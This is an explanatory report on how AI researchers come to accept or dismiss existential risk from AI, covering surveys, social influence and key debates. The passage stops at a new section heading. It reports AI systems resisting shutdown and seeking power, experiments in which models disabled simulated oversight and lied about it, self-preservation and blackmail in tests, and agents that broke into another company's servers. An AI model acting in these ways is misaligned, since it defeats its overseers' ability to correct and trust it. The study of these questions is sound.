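# Why AI researchers dismiss or accept existential risk from AI, and what changes their minds

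## The claim in dispute and the ways a mind can change

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Machine-learning researchers, who build computer systems that learn from data, disagree about the size of that chance almost as widely as anyone can disagree about a probability. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has estimated it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, believes it is effectively zero, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

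This report calls researchers *concerned* if they give the risk a substantial probability and *sceptical* if they give it a very low probability or none. Neither word implies a judgement of who is right. Some researchers have changed groups, while others have watched the same AI systems improve and stayed in the same group. Explaining either outcome requires knowing which of several claims a researcher accepted or rejected.

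### Two arguments and a premise about timing

Most studies of the disagreement put two arguments to researchers. One is the alignment argument. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a system, so they train it to score well on something they can measure, such as ratings from human evaluators, and hope that a high score goes with the intended behaviour. Alignment fails when the system scores well without behaving as intended. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) summarised the problem for the researchers they surveyed using the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a highly capable system will deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

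Researchers can easily produce small cases of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at finding correct ones. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

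The worry is about a highly capable AI system that pursues the wrong goal while its developers try to stop it. A system cannot finish its task once someone has switched it off, so a system that plans towards almost any goal has a reason to prevent shutdown. It needs no survival instinct, only a goal and enough understanding to see that shutdown would stop it from achieving that goal. Money and computing power would also help with most goals. The thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means is called instrumental convergence. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes Russell's view that any entity with a definite objective "will automatically act as if it also has instrumental goals". In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system, which would work against the people trying to contain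 it, with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

The case for existential risk relies on both arguments, that AI systems will be misaligned and that they will resist correction. A misaligned system does limited damage if its developers can correct it, and a system that resists correction is less of a threat if its goals match theirs. A researcher can accept one argument and reject the other, for instance by agreeing that AI systems will misinterpret their instructions but trusting that someone can always turn them off.

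Experiments have begun to produce evidence on the shutdown argument but have not settled it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists attempted self-preservation and blackmail among the behaviours for which evidence has accumulated in controlled experiments. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 such studies, covering models released up to mid-2025, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Both sceptics and concerned researchers can find support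 for their views in the review. Uuk and colleagues' main criticism was that none of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory, but they add that the theoretical arguments still stand, since the behaviour may appear only in more capable systems.

Neither argument contains a date. When AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work) will arrive is a separate premise, and Carlsmith's version of the case shows where it sits. He breaks the case into six claims about the period up to 2070:

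1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with very damaging results.
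5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Only the opening claim is mainly about timing. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that readers would picture something they or their children might live to see, but he says the main arguments "don't actually require" the systems to arrive within any particular period. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) accordingly lists timelines under preconditions, separately from misalignment and power-seeking.

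Two people with the same overall estimate of the risk can react differently to the same evidence if they doubt different premises. Suppose one sceptic gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. Another puts those chances at 80% and 2.5%. Both arrive at an overall risk of 2%. If an impressive new system then persuades both that AGI is 95% likely, the first sceptic's estimate rises to 9.5%, while the second's rises only to about 2.4%. Carlsmith's own overall estimate went from about 5% in April 2021 to more than 10% in May 2022, but those totals alone don't show which premises he revised.

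### Four states of belief

A researcher who never mentions existential risk could be in any of four states, which look alike from outside.

Some researchers have never considered the claim. They may know the phrase "AI safety" without having heard either argument. Field tried to detect this by asking experts to rate how well they knew particular concepts, such as instrumental convergence, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well".

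Others have considered the claim and judged it false. They may reject the alignment argument or the shutdown argument, or doubt that anyone will ever build AGI.

A researcher may also judge the claim true but not urgent. Grace and colleagues allowed for this by asking three questions about Russell's argument: whether it points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard the problem is. Most respondents rated the problem at least very important, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Field likewise separates technical objections, such as the belief that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, from objections about priority, such as the belief that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Agreement with that last statement is hard to interpret, because a researcher can agree with it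 whether they find both arguments sound or absurd.

Finally, a researcher may believe the claim without saying so. If enough members of a group do this, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which members misjudge what the others privately think and act on that misjudgment. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a paper on conformity among AI agents, reviews the research on humans. Prentice and Miller found in 1993 that college students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with alcohol, which kept a drinking culture going even though many were privately uncomfortable with it. Kuran extended the idea to politics in 1995, arguing that a regime that rests on such misperception can look solid for years and then collapse once people learn how many others dissent. Telling a group what its members really think can therefore change behaviour quickly, without any new argument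 about the issue itself.

A "change of mind" can be a move between any two of these states, except that nobody returns to never having considered the claim. A student who first hears the arguments at a conference and finds them silly has moved from never having considered the claim to thinking it false. Someone who thought the claim false may come to accept both arguments while still expecting AGI to be a century away. Someone who already accepted the arguments may come to expect AGI sooner and begin to worry in private. Someone who has privately believed the claim for years will look like a new convert to the public after giving an interview about it. These moves have different causes, and a study that records one probability per person will miss some of them.

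### Routes of change

A *technical argument* is a reasoned case about how people build AI systems and how those systems would behave, whether in a text, a talk or a conversation. If such arguments change researchers' minds, researchers should shift their views soon after meeting one, even in months when no notable AI system appears, and should be able to name the premise that persuaded them. People new to the arguments should shift most, because others have already considered them. Field tested the effect of arguments directly by randomly assigning each survey participant one of four texts: a warning by Russell, one by the technologist Bill Joy, one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary magazine article on AI that didn't discuss AGI or existential risk. If readers of the magazine article shift as much as the others, the arguments in the warnings cannot be the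 reason.

*Capability evidence* is what someone learns from seeing what working AI systems can do. If it changes minds, we would expect many researchers, with different friends and different reading, to change their views within months of the same release. The views they revise should also match what they saw. For example, a system that solves olympiad mathematics is mostly evidence about timing, while a system that disables its own monitor in a test is evidence about the shutdown argument. A famous release also sets off news coverage and talk among colleagues, so people seldom encounter this evidence on its own.

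Other people's views can influence a person in two ways. The classic source for this distinction is *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955). Informational influence, in the paper's definition, is influence to accept information from another person as evidence about reality. Normative influence is influence to conform to another person's positive expectations, meaning those that bring solidarity when met and alienation when not. The two usually occur together, but people can say things they disbelieve to fit in, or accept an opponent's view as evidence without wanting to please the opponent.

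To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard had 101 students pick which of three lines was the same length as a given line. The psychologist Solomon Asch, who devised the task, had found that people working alone made well under one error on average. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, each student seemed to be answering alongside three others, who agreed on an obviously wrong answer for 12 of every 18 lines.

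| Situation | Average errors in the group's direction, over two series of 18 lines |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Behind partitions, answering by button | 5.92 |
| Behind partitions, with theatre tickets for the groups that made fewest errors | 12.47 |
| Behind partitions, after writing down and signing one's own answer | 1.38 |

The partitions and buttons were the same in the last three situations. Making the students into a team more than doubled the errors, although the prize was for accuracy, and seven of the fifteen team members mentioned without prompting that they felt obligated to the others. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to normative influence. They attributed the errors that persisted without such pressure to informational influence, in which students took the agreement of three strangers as evidence against what they saw themselves. The figure of 5.92 probably overstates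 informational influence, since many students did not realize that the others could not identify them.

People can see how long a line is but can't observe the long-run danger of AI, so the experiment's numbers don't carry over to machine learning, though the pattern might. Students yielded somewhat more when they judged the lines from memory, which fits the authors' expectation that uncertain people are easier to influence. The authors also proposed, without data, that people give less weight to others' judgements as evidence when they think those others are just as uncertain. If that is right, people who are all guessing at an answer could still easily conform to one another, but would have less reason to defer to one another's judgement.

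If informational influence changes researchers' views, the change should last, still appear in anonymous answers, and depend on how competent the people who persuaded them seem. *Influencing and Conforming*, a textbook chapter, describes private acceptance as the normal result of this kind of influence. Normative influence should make researchers say different things in public than they write in an anonymous questionnaire, and their stated views should shift when they join or leave an employer or a circle of friends. The signed answers in the experiment also suggest that researchers already on record with an opinion will be harder for a group to move.

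*Motivated reasoning* is judging an argument by whether one wants its conclusion to be true. A researcher might not want to hear that their life's work is dangerous, and someone paid to reduce the danger might not want to hear that it is imaginary. Signs of motivated reasoning are that a person demands proof of the unwelcome conclusion but accepts the welcome one on a rough argument, or that their opinions change with their interests more than with the evidence. People are quick to see this in their opponents. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how speakers reason about AI risk, records several who attribute complacency to denial of an unsettling prospect, and another who attributes talk of existential risk to male status anxiety. Even if such a diagnosis is correct, the belief may still be true.

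### When deferring to others is rational

A good scientist has reason to consider colleagues' opinions as well as arguments and capability evidence, because colleagues have read papers and run experiments that the scientist has not, and their conclusions carry some of that information. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) distinguishes two kinds of adviser, gurus and peers. One adopts whatever one expects a guru would believe given one's own extra evidence, and gives a peer's conclusions the same weight as one's own. Even a colleague whose judgement is only somewhat better than chance deserves some weight, and probability theory gives a way to work out how much.

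Suppose a researcher gives the claim a probability of 2%, and a respected colleague who had been a sceptic announces a change of view. How much this should change the researcher's estimate depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the colleague's change would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the ratio is 5, the researcher should multiply the odds by 5. A probability of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, so the new odds are 5 to 49, which is a probability of 5/54, or about 9%.

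Then a second colleague, who worked independently, changes their view, again with a ratio of 5. The odds become 25 to 49, a probability of about 34%. If the ratios are right, the researcher was right to move this far from near-dismissal without reading any arguments.

The two colleagues' opinions may well not be independent. If the second simply copied the first, and would have done so whether the claim was true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 9%. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defended a general principle that opinions add nothing unless they are independent. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that this is not true in general, because a follower may exercise some judgement. Suppose the second colleague would follow the first nine times in ten if the claim were true and six times in ten if it were false. The ratio is then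 1.5, and the probability rises from 9% to about 13%. Most real followers probably fall somewhere between a pure copyist and an independent judge.

Colleagues who look into the matter and stay sceptical are evidence too. Suppose the ratio of 5 arose because a colleague who looked into the claim had a 50% chance of changing their mind if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false. The chances of staying sceptical are then 50% and 90%, so a colleague who does so lowers the original 2% to about 1.1%. Someone who hears only about the converts will therefore end up with too high a probability, even if their arithmetic is correct, and someone who hears only from the sceptics will end up with one that is too low.

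Deference therefore does not show that a researcher has stopped thinking, but it does make the group's agreement weaker evidence than it would be if each member had judged the question independently. If ten researchers changed their minds because they trusted one colleague, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that colleague's own view.

### Problems of measurement

Nearly all the evidence on why researchers change their minds relies on *self-report*, people's own accounts of what they believe and why, which can be sincere but wrong. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), Vael Gates asks Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher in Toronto, what motivates his work. He replies, "I don't think our motivations are very clear to us", and then guesses that status comes first. Few people would volunteer status as their reason for a belief about human extinction. A researcher who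 credits an argument with changing their mind may have been open to it because friends already believed it, perhaps without realizing this.

Self-reported probabilities can depend on how a question is worded, so an apparent change of mind between two surveys may reflect only a change in wording. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question. The estimates were far lower when the question included examples of very improbable events.

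*Selection effects* arise when the people in a study differ from the group they are meant to represent. The response rate was about 15% for Grace and colleagues' survey and 10% for Field's. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague about the topic to limit selection effects, and found no sign of a large one. Other samples include only one side, such as AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, where everyone interviewed was already concerned about the risk and worked at least part of the time on reducing it. AI Impacts warns that this gave them an incentive to read the evidence as strong. Personal stories have the same bias, because researchers who read the arguments and remain unimpressed seldom write essays about it.

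*Demand effects* arise when participants give the answer they think the researcher wants. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience of a Harvard event before and after Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. They acknowledge that seeing the same questions again may have put attendees under social pressure to report a higher risk. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. The design was also open to selection effects, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 89 of roughly 180 people completed both polls.

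The Harvard poll also had no *control group*, a comparable set of people who answered the same questions without attending. This is a modest weakness over a single evening, because little else happens between the two polls, but a severe one over several years, when people also encounter new AI systems, new arguments and new opinions among colleagues. An individual's story can never have a control, because nobody can observe the same researcher in a world where the latest chatbot did not appear. Field's magazine article provides a proper comparison, but its 111 participants were divided among four texts, so each text had at most about 28 readers, too few to detect a modest effect reliably.

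## How dismissal became the usual public view in machine learning

Several news articles in 2014 and 2015 reported that famous people outside the field were warning that AI might wipe out humanity, while the researchers who built AI were not worried. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had set out the case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had voiced concern. In *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, Naam (2015) remarked that none of those three had worked substantially on AI, as far as he knew, and turned to people who had.

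### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the comparison that stuck. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he likened worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a planet nobody has landed on. In an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology" and said he saw no realistic path from that work to the danger Musk and Hawking described.

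This objection is about timing and leaves open whether a very capable system would be misaligned or would resist shutdown. Ng sometimes added another objection. In 2017 he told Stanford Graduate School of Business that there was no clear path to sentient AI and that it might take hundreds or thousands of years. Neither the alignment argument nor the shutdown argument depends on a machine being sentient, so this second objection does not address what Bostrom's side was claiming.

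Stuart Russell had already attacked the argument that the danger is too distant to worry about in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), an essay for the online magazine Edge. He cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. The story is good evidence that a leading expert can be confidently wrong about what is possible, but weak evidence of how often that happens, because people rarely retell the cases in which an expert dismissed an idea and nothing came of it.

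Russell also countered the Mars comparison by saying that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once. He and Ng disagree mainly about whether anyone can do useful safety work before knowing what the dangerous technology will look like, so agreeing on a date for AGI would not necessarily settle their dispute.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had an objection that did not depend on when advanced AI might arrive. Naam quotes his complaint that the popular dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy". Etzioni thought a system could be extremely clever without acting on its own. This challenges the shutdown argument, which applies only to systems that plan towards goals. The usual reply is that developers will give systems goals, because a system that pursues a goal for its owner is worth more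 than one that only answers questions.

The blogger Scott Alexander complained that articles about researchers dismissing AI risk kept quoting the same few people. In response, his *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) named ten prominent living researchers, including Russell, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. A list compiled this way shows that some researchers were concerned, but not what share of the field they made up. Alexander also included anyone who had made strong statements about a near-term "singularity", whether or not they feared it. The list included the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked forward to machines succeeding humanity.

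The quotations in it reveal more about the social climate. David McAllester, one of the ten, wrote that most academic computer scientists "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence". Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision, introduced his interest in the subject by saying he risked "going out on a limb" in proper scientific circles. Russell reported that senior people who had never shown concern in public privately thought the field should take the issue very seriously. If he was right, some of the researchers who stayed silent believed the claim. But Russell wanted more colleagues to speak up, and he gave no names or numbers.

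Alexander thought the two camps disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Even LeCun, whom he called probably the most vocal sceptic, had said that people should think about an unlikely and distant AI uprising and design precautions against it. Alexander wrote that both sides wanted a few bright people to begin preliminary work and nobody to ban AI research. This fairly describes what they recommended in 2015, but they differed widely on how likely the danger was, and that difference would matter more once the recommendations became more demanding.

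### What 80 fellows said in 2016

Etzioni tried to settle the matter with data. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous poll on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) replied. The poll's only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

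| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and reported in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5% of the fellows placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The headline said experts did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity.

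Six weeks later the same magazine published a reply by Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, titled *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that the poll had not asked about threats. Etzioni had got from "more than 25 years" to "not a threat" by assuming that a danger more than 25 years away does not count. By that standard, they wrote, people could ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Russell was also one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known concerned researchers as evidence that experts were not concerned. Bostrom thought that the dates in his own expert surveys were, if anything, too early.

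Dafoe and Russell noted that the same table supports a very different headline, since 75% of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. Bostrom had polled the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the consequences of human-level machine intelligence, and more than half of those who responded gave at least a 15% chance that it would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This is better evidence than Etzioni's on the question in dispute, but Dafoe and Russell did not mention that the figure combines two outcomes. Someone who expected mass unemployment and no danger of extinction could have given the same 15%.

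Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He defended the poll as "unique data" and did not address the complaint that it had no question about risk.

Dafoe and Russell's logic was right, but the poll still contains some information about scepticism. A quarter of the fellows said "never", which is a reason to reject the whole case, and the category "more than 25 years" had no upper limit. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* (2025) reprints one fellow's comment: "Centuries most likely. But not never." Someone who expects a danger in several centuries can reasonably leave it to later generations. Etzioni himself seems to have considered the claim possible but not urgent. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I.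 Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about over 50 to 100 years or more. The headline on his article, however, said that experts had judged the claim false.

He also had evidence about AI capabilities to support his view. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science test. Thousands of teams entered, and none scored above 60%. It was reasonable to draw on this result in 2016, but it only reflected the systems of that time, and AI systems have long since passed tests of that kind.

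### The smoke-filled room

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, doubted that such statements about timing came from forecasts. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he used a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley to explain the calm.

Latané and Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups made up of three real students, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

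The groups of three reported the smoke far less often than the lone students' behavior would predict. If each of the three had independently had a lone student's 75% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them would was 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%. Someone should therefore have reported the smoke in about 98% of the groups, but someone did in only three out of eight.

Yudkowsky attributed this to pluralistic ignorance. No student wants to panic over nothing, so each tries to look calm while checking the other two, who look calm as well. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but people can leave without looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

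AI, he argued, will never provide such a signal, because every advance can be read in two ways. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned both that AI had progressed and that chess was easier to automate than they had supposed. He argued that experts won't see AGI coming either, because they judge its distance by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

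Yudkowsky's most pointed evidence is an anecdote from a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had been agreeing that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named high accuracy on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then got 50–60% right, and the panellist thought 80–90% was out of reach. A few months later, a new result reached about 70%. This did not disprove the forecast, but Yudkowsky took the panel's hesitation as a sign that they had no detailed forecast behind their confidence about decades. They may also have hesitated out of ordinary caution, because a stranger had asked them to be exact in public.

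The comparison between the smoke-filled room and a research field is open to several objections. Embarrassment is only one possible explanation of the experiment's results. A student who sees two people ignoring smoke also has some reason to conclude that it is harmless, an effect called informational influence, and the figures do not separate this from the fear of looking silly. One reader of the essay objected that people also obey fire alarms because schools drill them to. Another pointed out that people invented alarms for a danger they had seen many times, whereas nobody has yet seen an AGI.

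Researchers also have years to argue in print, whereas the students had minutes and, in Yudkowsky's telling, did little but glance at each other. Researchers can also agree on signals beforehand, as Etzioni later tried to do. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists his proposed "canaries", including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. Language models have since mastered Winograd schemas, and researchers continued to disagree about what that meant, much as Yudkowsky would have expected.

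The largest difference is that everyone in the experiment could see the smoke, whereas most sceptics deny that there is any sign of danger. If they mean what they say, their calm reflects their beliefs and needs no social explanation. The analogy holds only for researchers who are privately more worried than they appear, and who wrongly take their colleagues' calm as a sign that those colleagues aren't worried. Someone would have to ask researchers to find out whether this is true of them.

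### What language researchers thought of each other

In May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, a poll of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports the results. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of a series of statements, then guessed, in bands of 20 percentage points, what share of their colleagues would agree. The researchers analysed answers from 327 people who had co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of all who qualified. Americans and Twitter users were probably overrepresented.

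One survey statement was that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of the language researchers who took a side, 36% agreed. This is a lower bar than existential risk, because humanity could survive a nuclear war, and "plausible" could mean almost any probability. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed with a less extreme statement, and others rejected the idea that AI systems make decisions at all. Even so, the 36% agreed with a claim that public spokesmen for the field had been treating as science fiction.

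Pluralistic ignorance also requires that researchers *misjudge* how many colleagues agree. The survey found some big errors of this kind on other questions. Respondents guessed that 47% of the field believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, when only 17% did. They also underestimated by 19 points how many thought most NLP research was of dubious scientific value. Michael and colleagues report no such misjudgement about catastrophe. On AGI, 58% agreed that it should be a significant concern for the field, and the guesses showed that respondents already knew the field was divided.

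So the survey gives no good evidence of pluralistic ignorance about AI catastrophe, though it can't fully rule it out. People who don't know what their colleagues think tend to guess near 50%, which would inflate the guesses for any minority view and could hide a tendency to underestimate it. A researcher may also know that a third of the field shares a worry and still keep quiet in front of the other two thirds. That would be normative influence without any mistake about the numbers, which is a simpler explanation of public silence than Yudkowsky's.

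### The sceptics' own reasons

Sceptics explain their dismissal differently, partly by pointing to history. AI has gone through several cycles in which researchers or their admirers promised too much, disappointment followed, and funders withdrew. In 2013 LeCun wrote, "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades". Someone with that history in mind sees talk of superintelligence as another inflated promise, even when it comes as a warning. The record justifies doubting confident dates for AGI, but it provides less evidence about what would happen if AGI arrived.

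Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the metasurvey, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that language researchers, anxious to counter hype, had begun to understate what their systems could do. Papers kept citing the failures of older models as though newer, much better ones still had them. He warned that researchers who are wrong about what AI can do lose the credibility they need to warn about harms it is already causing, such as biased screening of job applicants, and that they leave everyone less prepared for much more capable systems. Bowman was writing about claims in research papers, and he did not measure whether the habit lowered anyone's estimate of existential risk. It probably had some effect, because researchers in a field that systematically understates progress have worse evidence about what AI can do.

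Another objection is that nobody can test claims about the distant future. A group of sceptics writing in the magazine Noema granted that extinction through rogue superintelligent AI is "not an impossibility" but thought it unlikely. They argued that the unknowns multiply so fast further ahead that planning around such forecasts is impractical. This is a good reason to distrust detailed scenarios, but alone it does not support a low probability, because the same unknowns make confident reassurance hard to justify. McAllester recalled that the AI pioneer John McCarthy put the time to human-level AI at between five and five hundred years. From this, McAllester concluded that it was prudent to consider safety.

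The complaint that existential risk draws attention away from present harms is about priorities. Ng told his Stanford audience that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the more serious problem of job displacement. Ananya Karanam and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, and the answers were very different from the headlines about long-term existential threats. But a person's greatest worry is a poor guide to their other beliefs, since someone can worry more about fraud this year than about a 5% chance of disaster in 2060. In the metasurvey, the two kinds of concern seemed to go together. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely to agree that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and Michael and colleagues suggest that this pessimism may come from the harm technology already does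 to those groups.

Researchers can dismiss existential risk without assuming that AI will stay weak. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that AI may transform society as electricity did. It argues that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so doesn't require drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. Impressive new systems weaken this position much less than they weaken the comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars.

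### Do careers and funding explain it?

Many concerned people suspect that sceptics are protecting their own interests, since researchers have built careers on AI and their grants, salaries and students depend on its good name. Yudkowsky hinted at this when he described someone who would find it "much more comfortable" to believe there was nothing to work on. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) analyses the root causes of scepticism, compares it to other kinds of scepticism about science, and proposes ways to reduce it among AI researchers. That approach assumes the sceptics are wrong, which is still in dispute.

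Some sceptics did mention money. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Yoshua Bengio worried that fear-mongering could turn away investors and students, and that people who believed the claims might target researchers. He later changed his mind and came to question his own earlier motives. LeCun likewise disliked hype because he had seen what it did to the field. These remarks show that researchers had a professional reason to want less public alarm. They don't show that this reason produced their belief, since people who sincerely thought the claims were false would also object to the harm they caused.

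The desire for funding can also give people a reason to raise alarm about AI. A company can attract investors by hinting that its product may soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, and The Conversation's *Will AI spell the end of humanity?* argues that proclaiming an existential threat "attracts generous funding". If the desire for funding can explain both dismissal and alarm, it does not help predict which view someone will take. Ng also fits the theory poorly, because he told a business school that the industry was about to put people out of work, which someone concerned only with protecting its reputation would be unlikely to do.

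The metasurvey allows a rough statistical check of whether financial self-interest governs beliefs about catastrophe. People in industry have the most direct financial stake in AI, and their answers to one question fit that interest. 58% of them agreed that private firms have too much influence over the field, compared with 82% of academics. If the same interest governed beliefs about catastrophe, industry researchers should have been noticeably less likely to think one plausible. Michael and colleagues list the ten strongest correlations between respondents' backgrounds and their answers. Job sector appears in three of them, but none of the three involves catastrophe. Any correlation between job sector and belief in catastrophe was therefore no stronger than the weakest on the list, which was 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

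That counts against a large effect of working for a company. But it doesn't show whether academics and industry researchers are both influenced by not wanting to hear that the work they enjoy might be harmful. To find out, someone would have to follow the same researchers through changes in their work and funding. For now, career interest plausibly explains what researchers said to journalists, but it hasn't been shown to explain what they believed.

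### The price of speaking up

The norm has weakened since 2022. In *Existential Risk?*, a later letter to his newsletter's readers, Ng wrote that fears about AI now had "buy-in from prominent scientists". He was still unpersuaded, but he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, partly because he thought highly of some of those who were concerned, and he was arranging to talk to them. This was a much more open position than his earlier remark about Mars. The change also counts against the bleakest reading of Yudkowsky's essay, that concern could not become respectable until it was too late.

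Ridicule did not disappear. In his post *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that "serenely self-confident people" didn't just disagree with him but ridiculed him, citing the whole existing order of the world against him. He adds that the most worried camp was also unhappy with him over the probability of doom he had given.

A researcher who now works on safety inside an AI company may risk losing a job as well as a reputation for good sense. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said, without being more specific, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and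 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers give a different account. Korbak said that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, in July. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

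Without knowing what they shared, an outsider can't tell which account is right. Either way, the case is about what people say, and nobody involved has suggested that the firings changed anyone's views on the dangers of AI. The researchers say they fear that the company's communications about the firings have made colleagues who still work there less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they are right, employees' public statements will become a poorer guide to their beliefs. The same would happen if OpenAI's account were true but employees doubted it.

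## Ninety-seven interviews with machine-learning researchers in 2022

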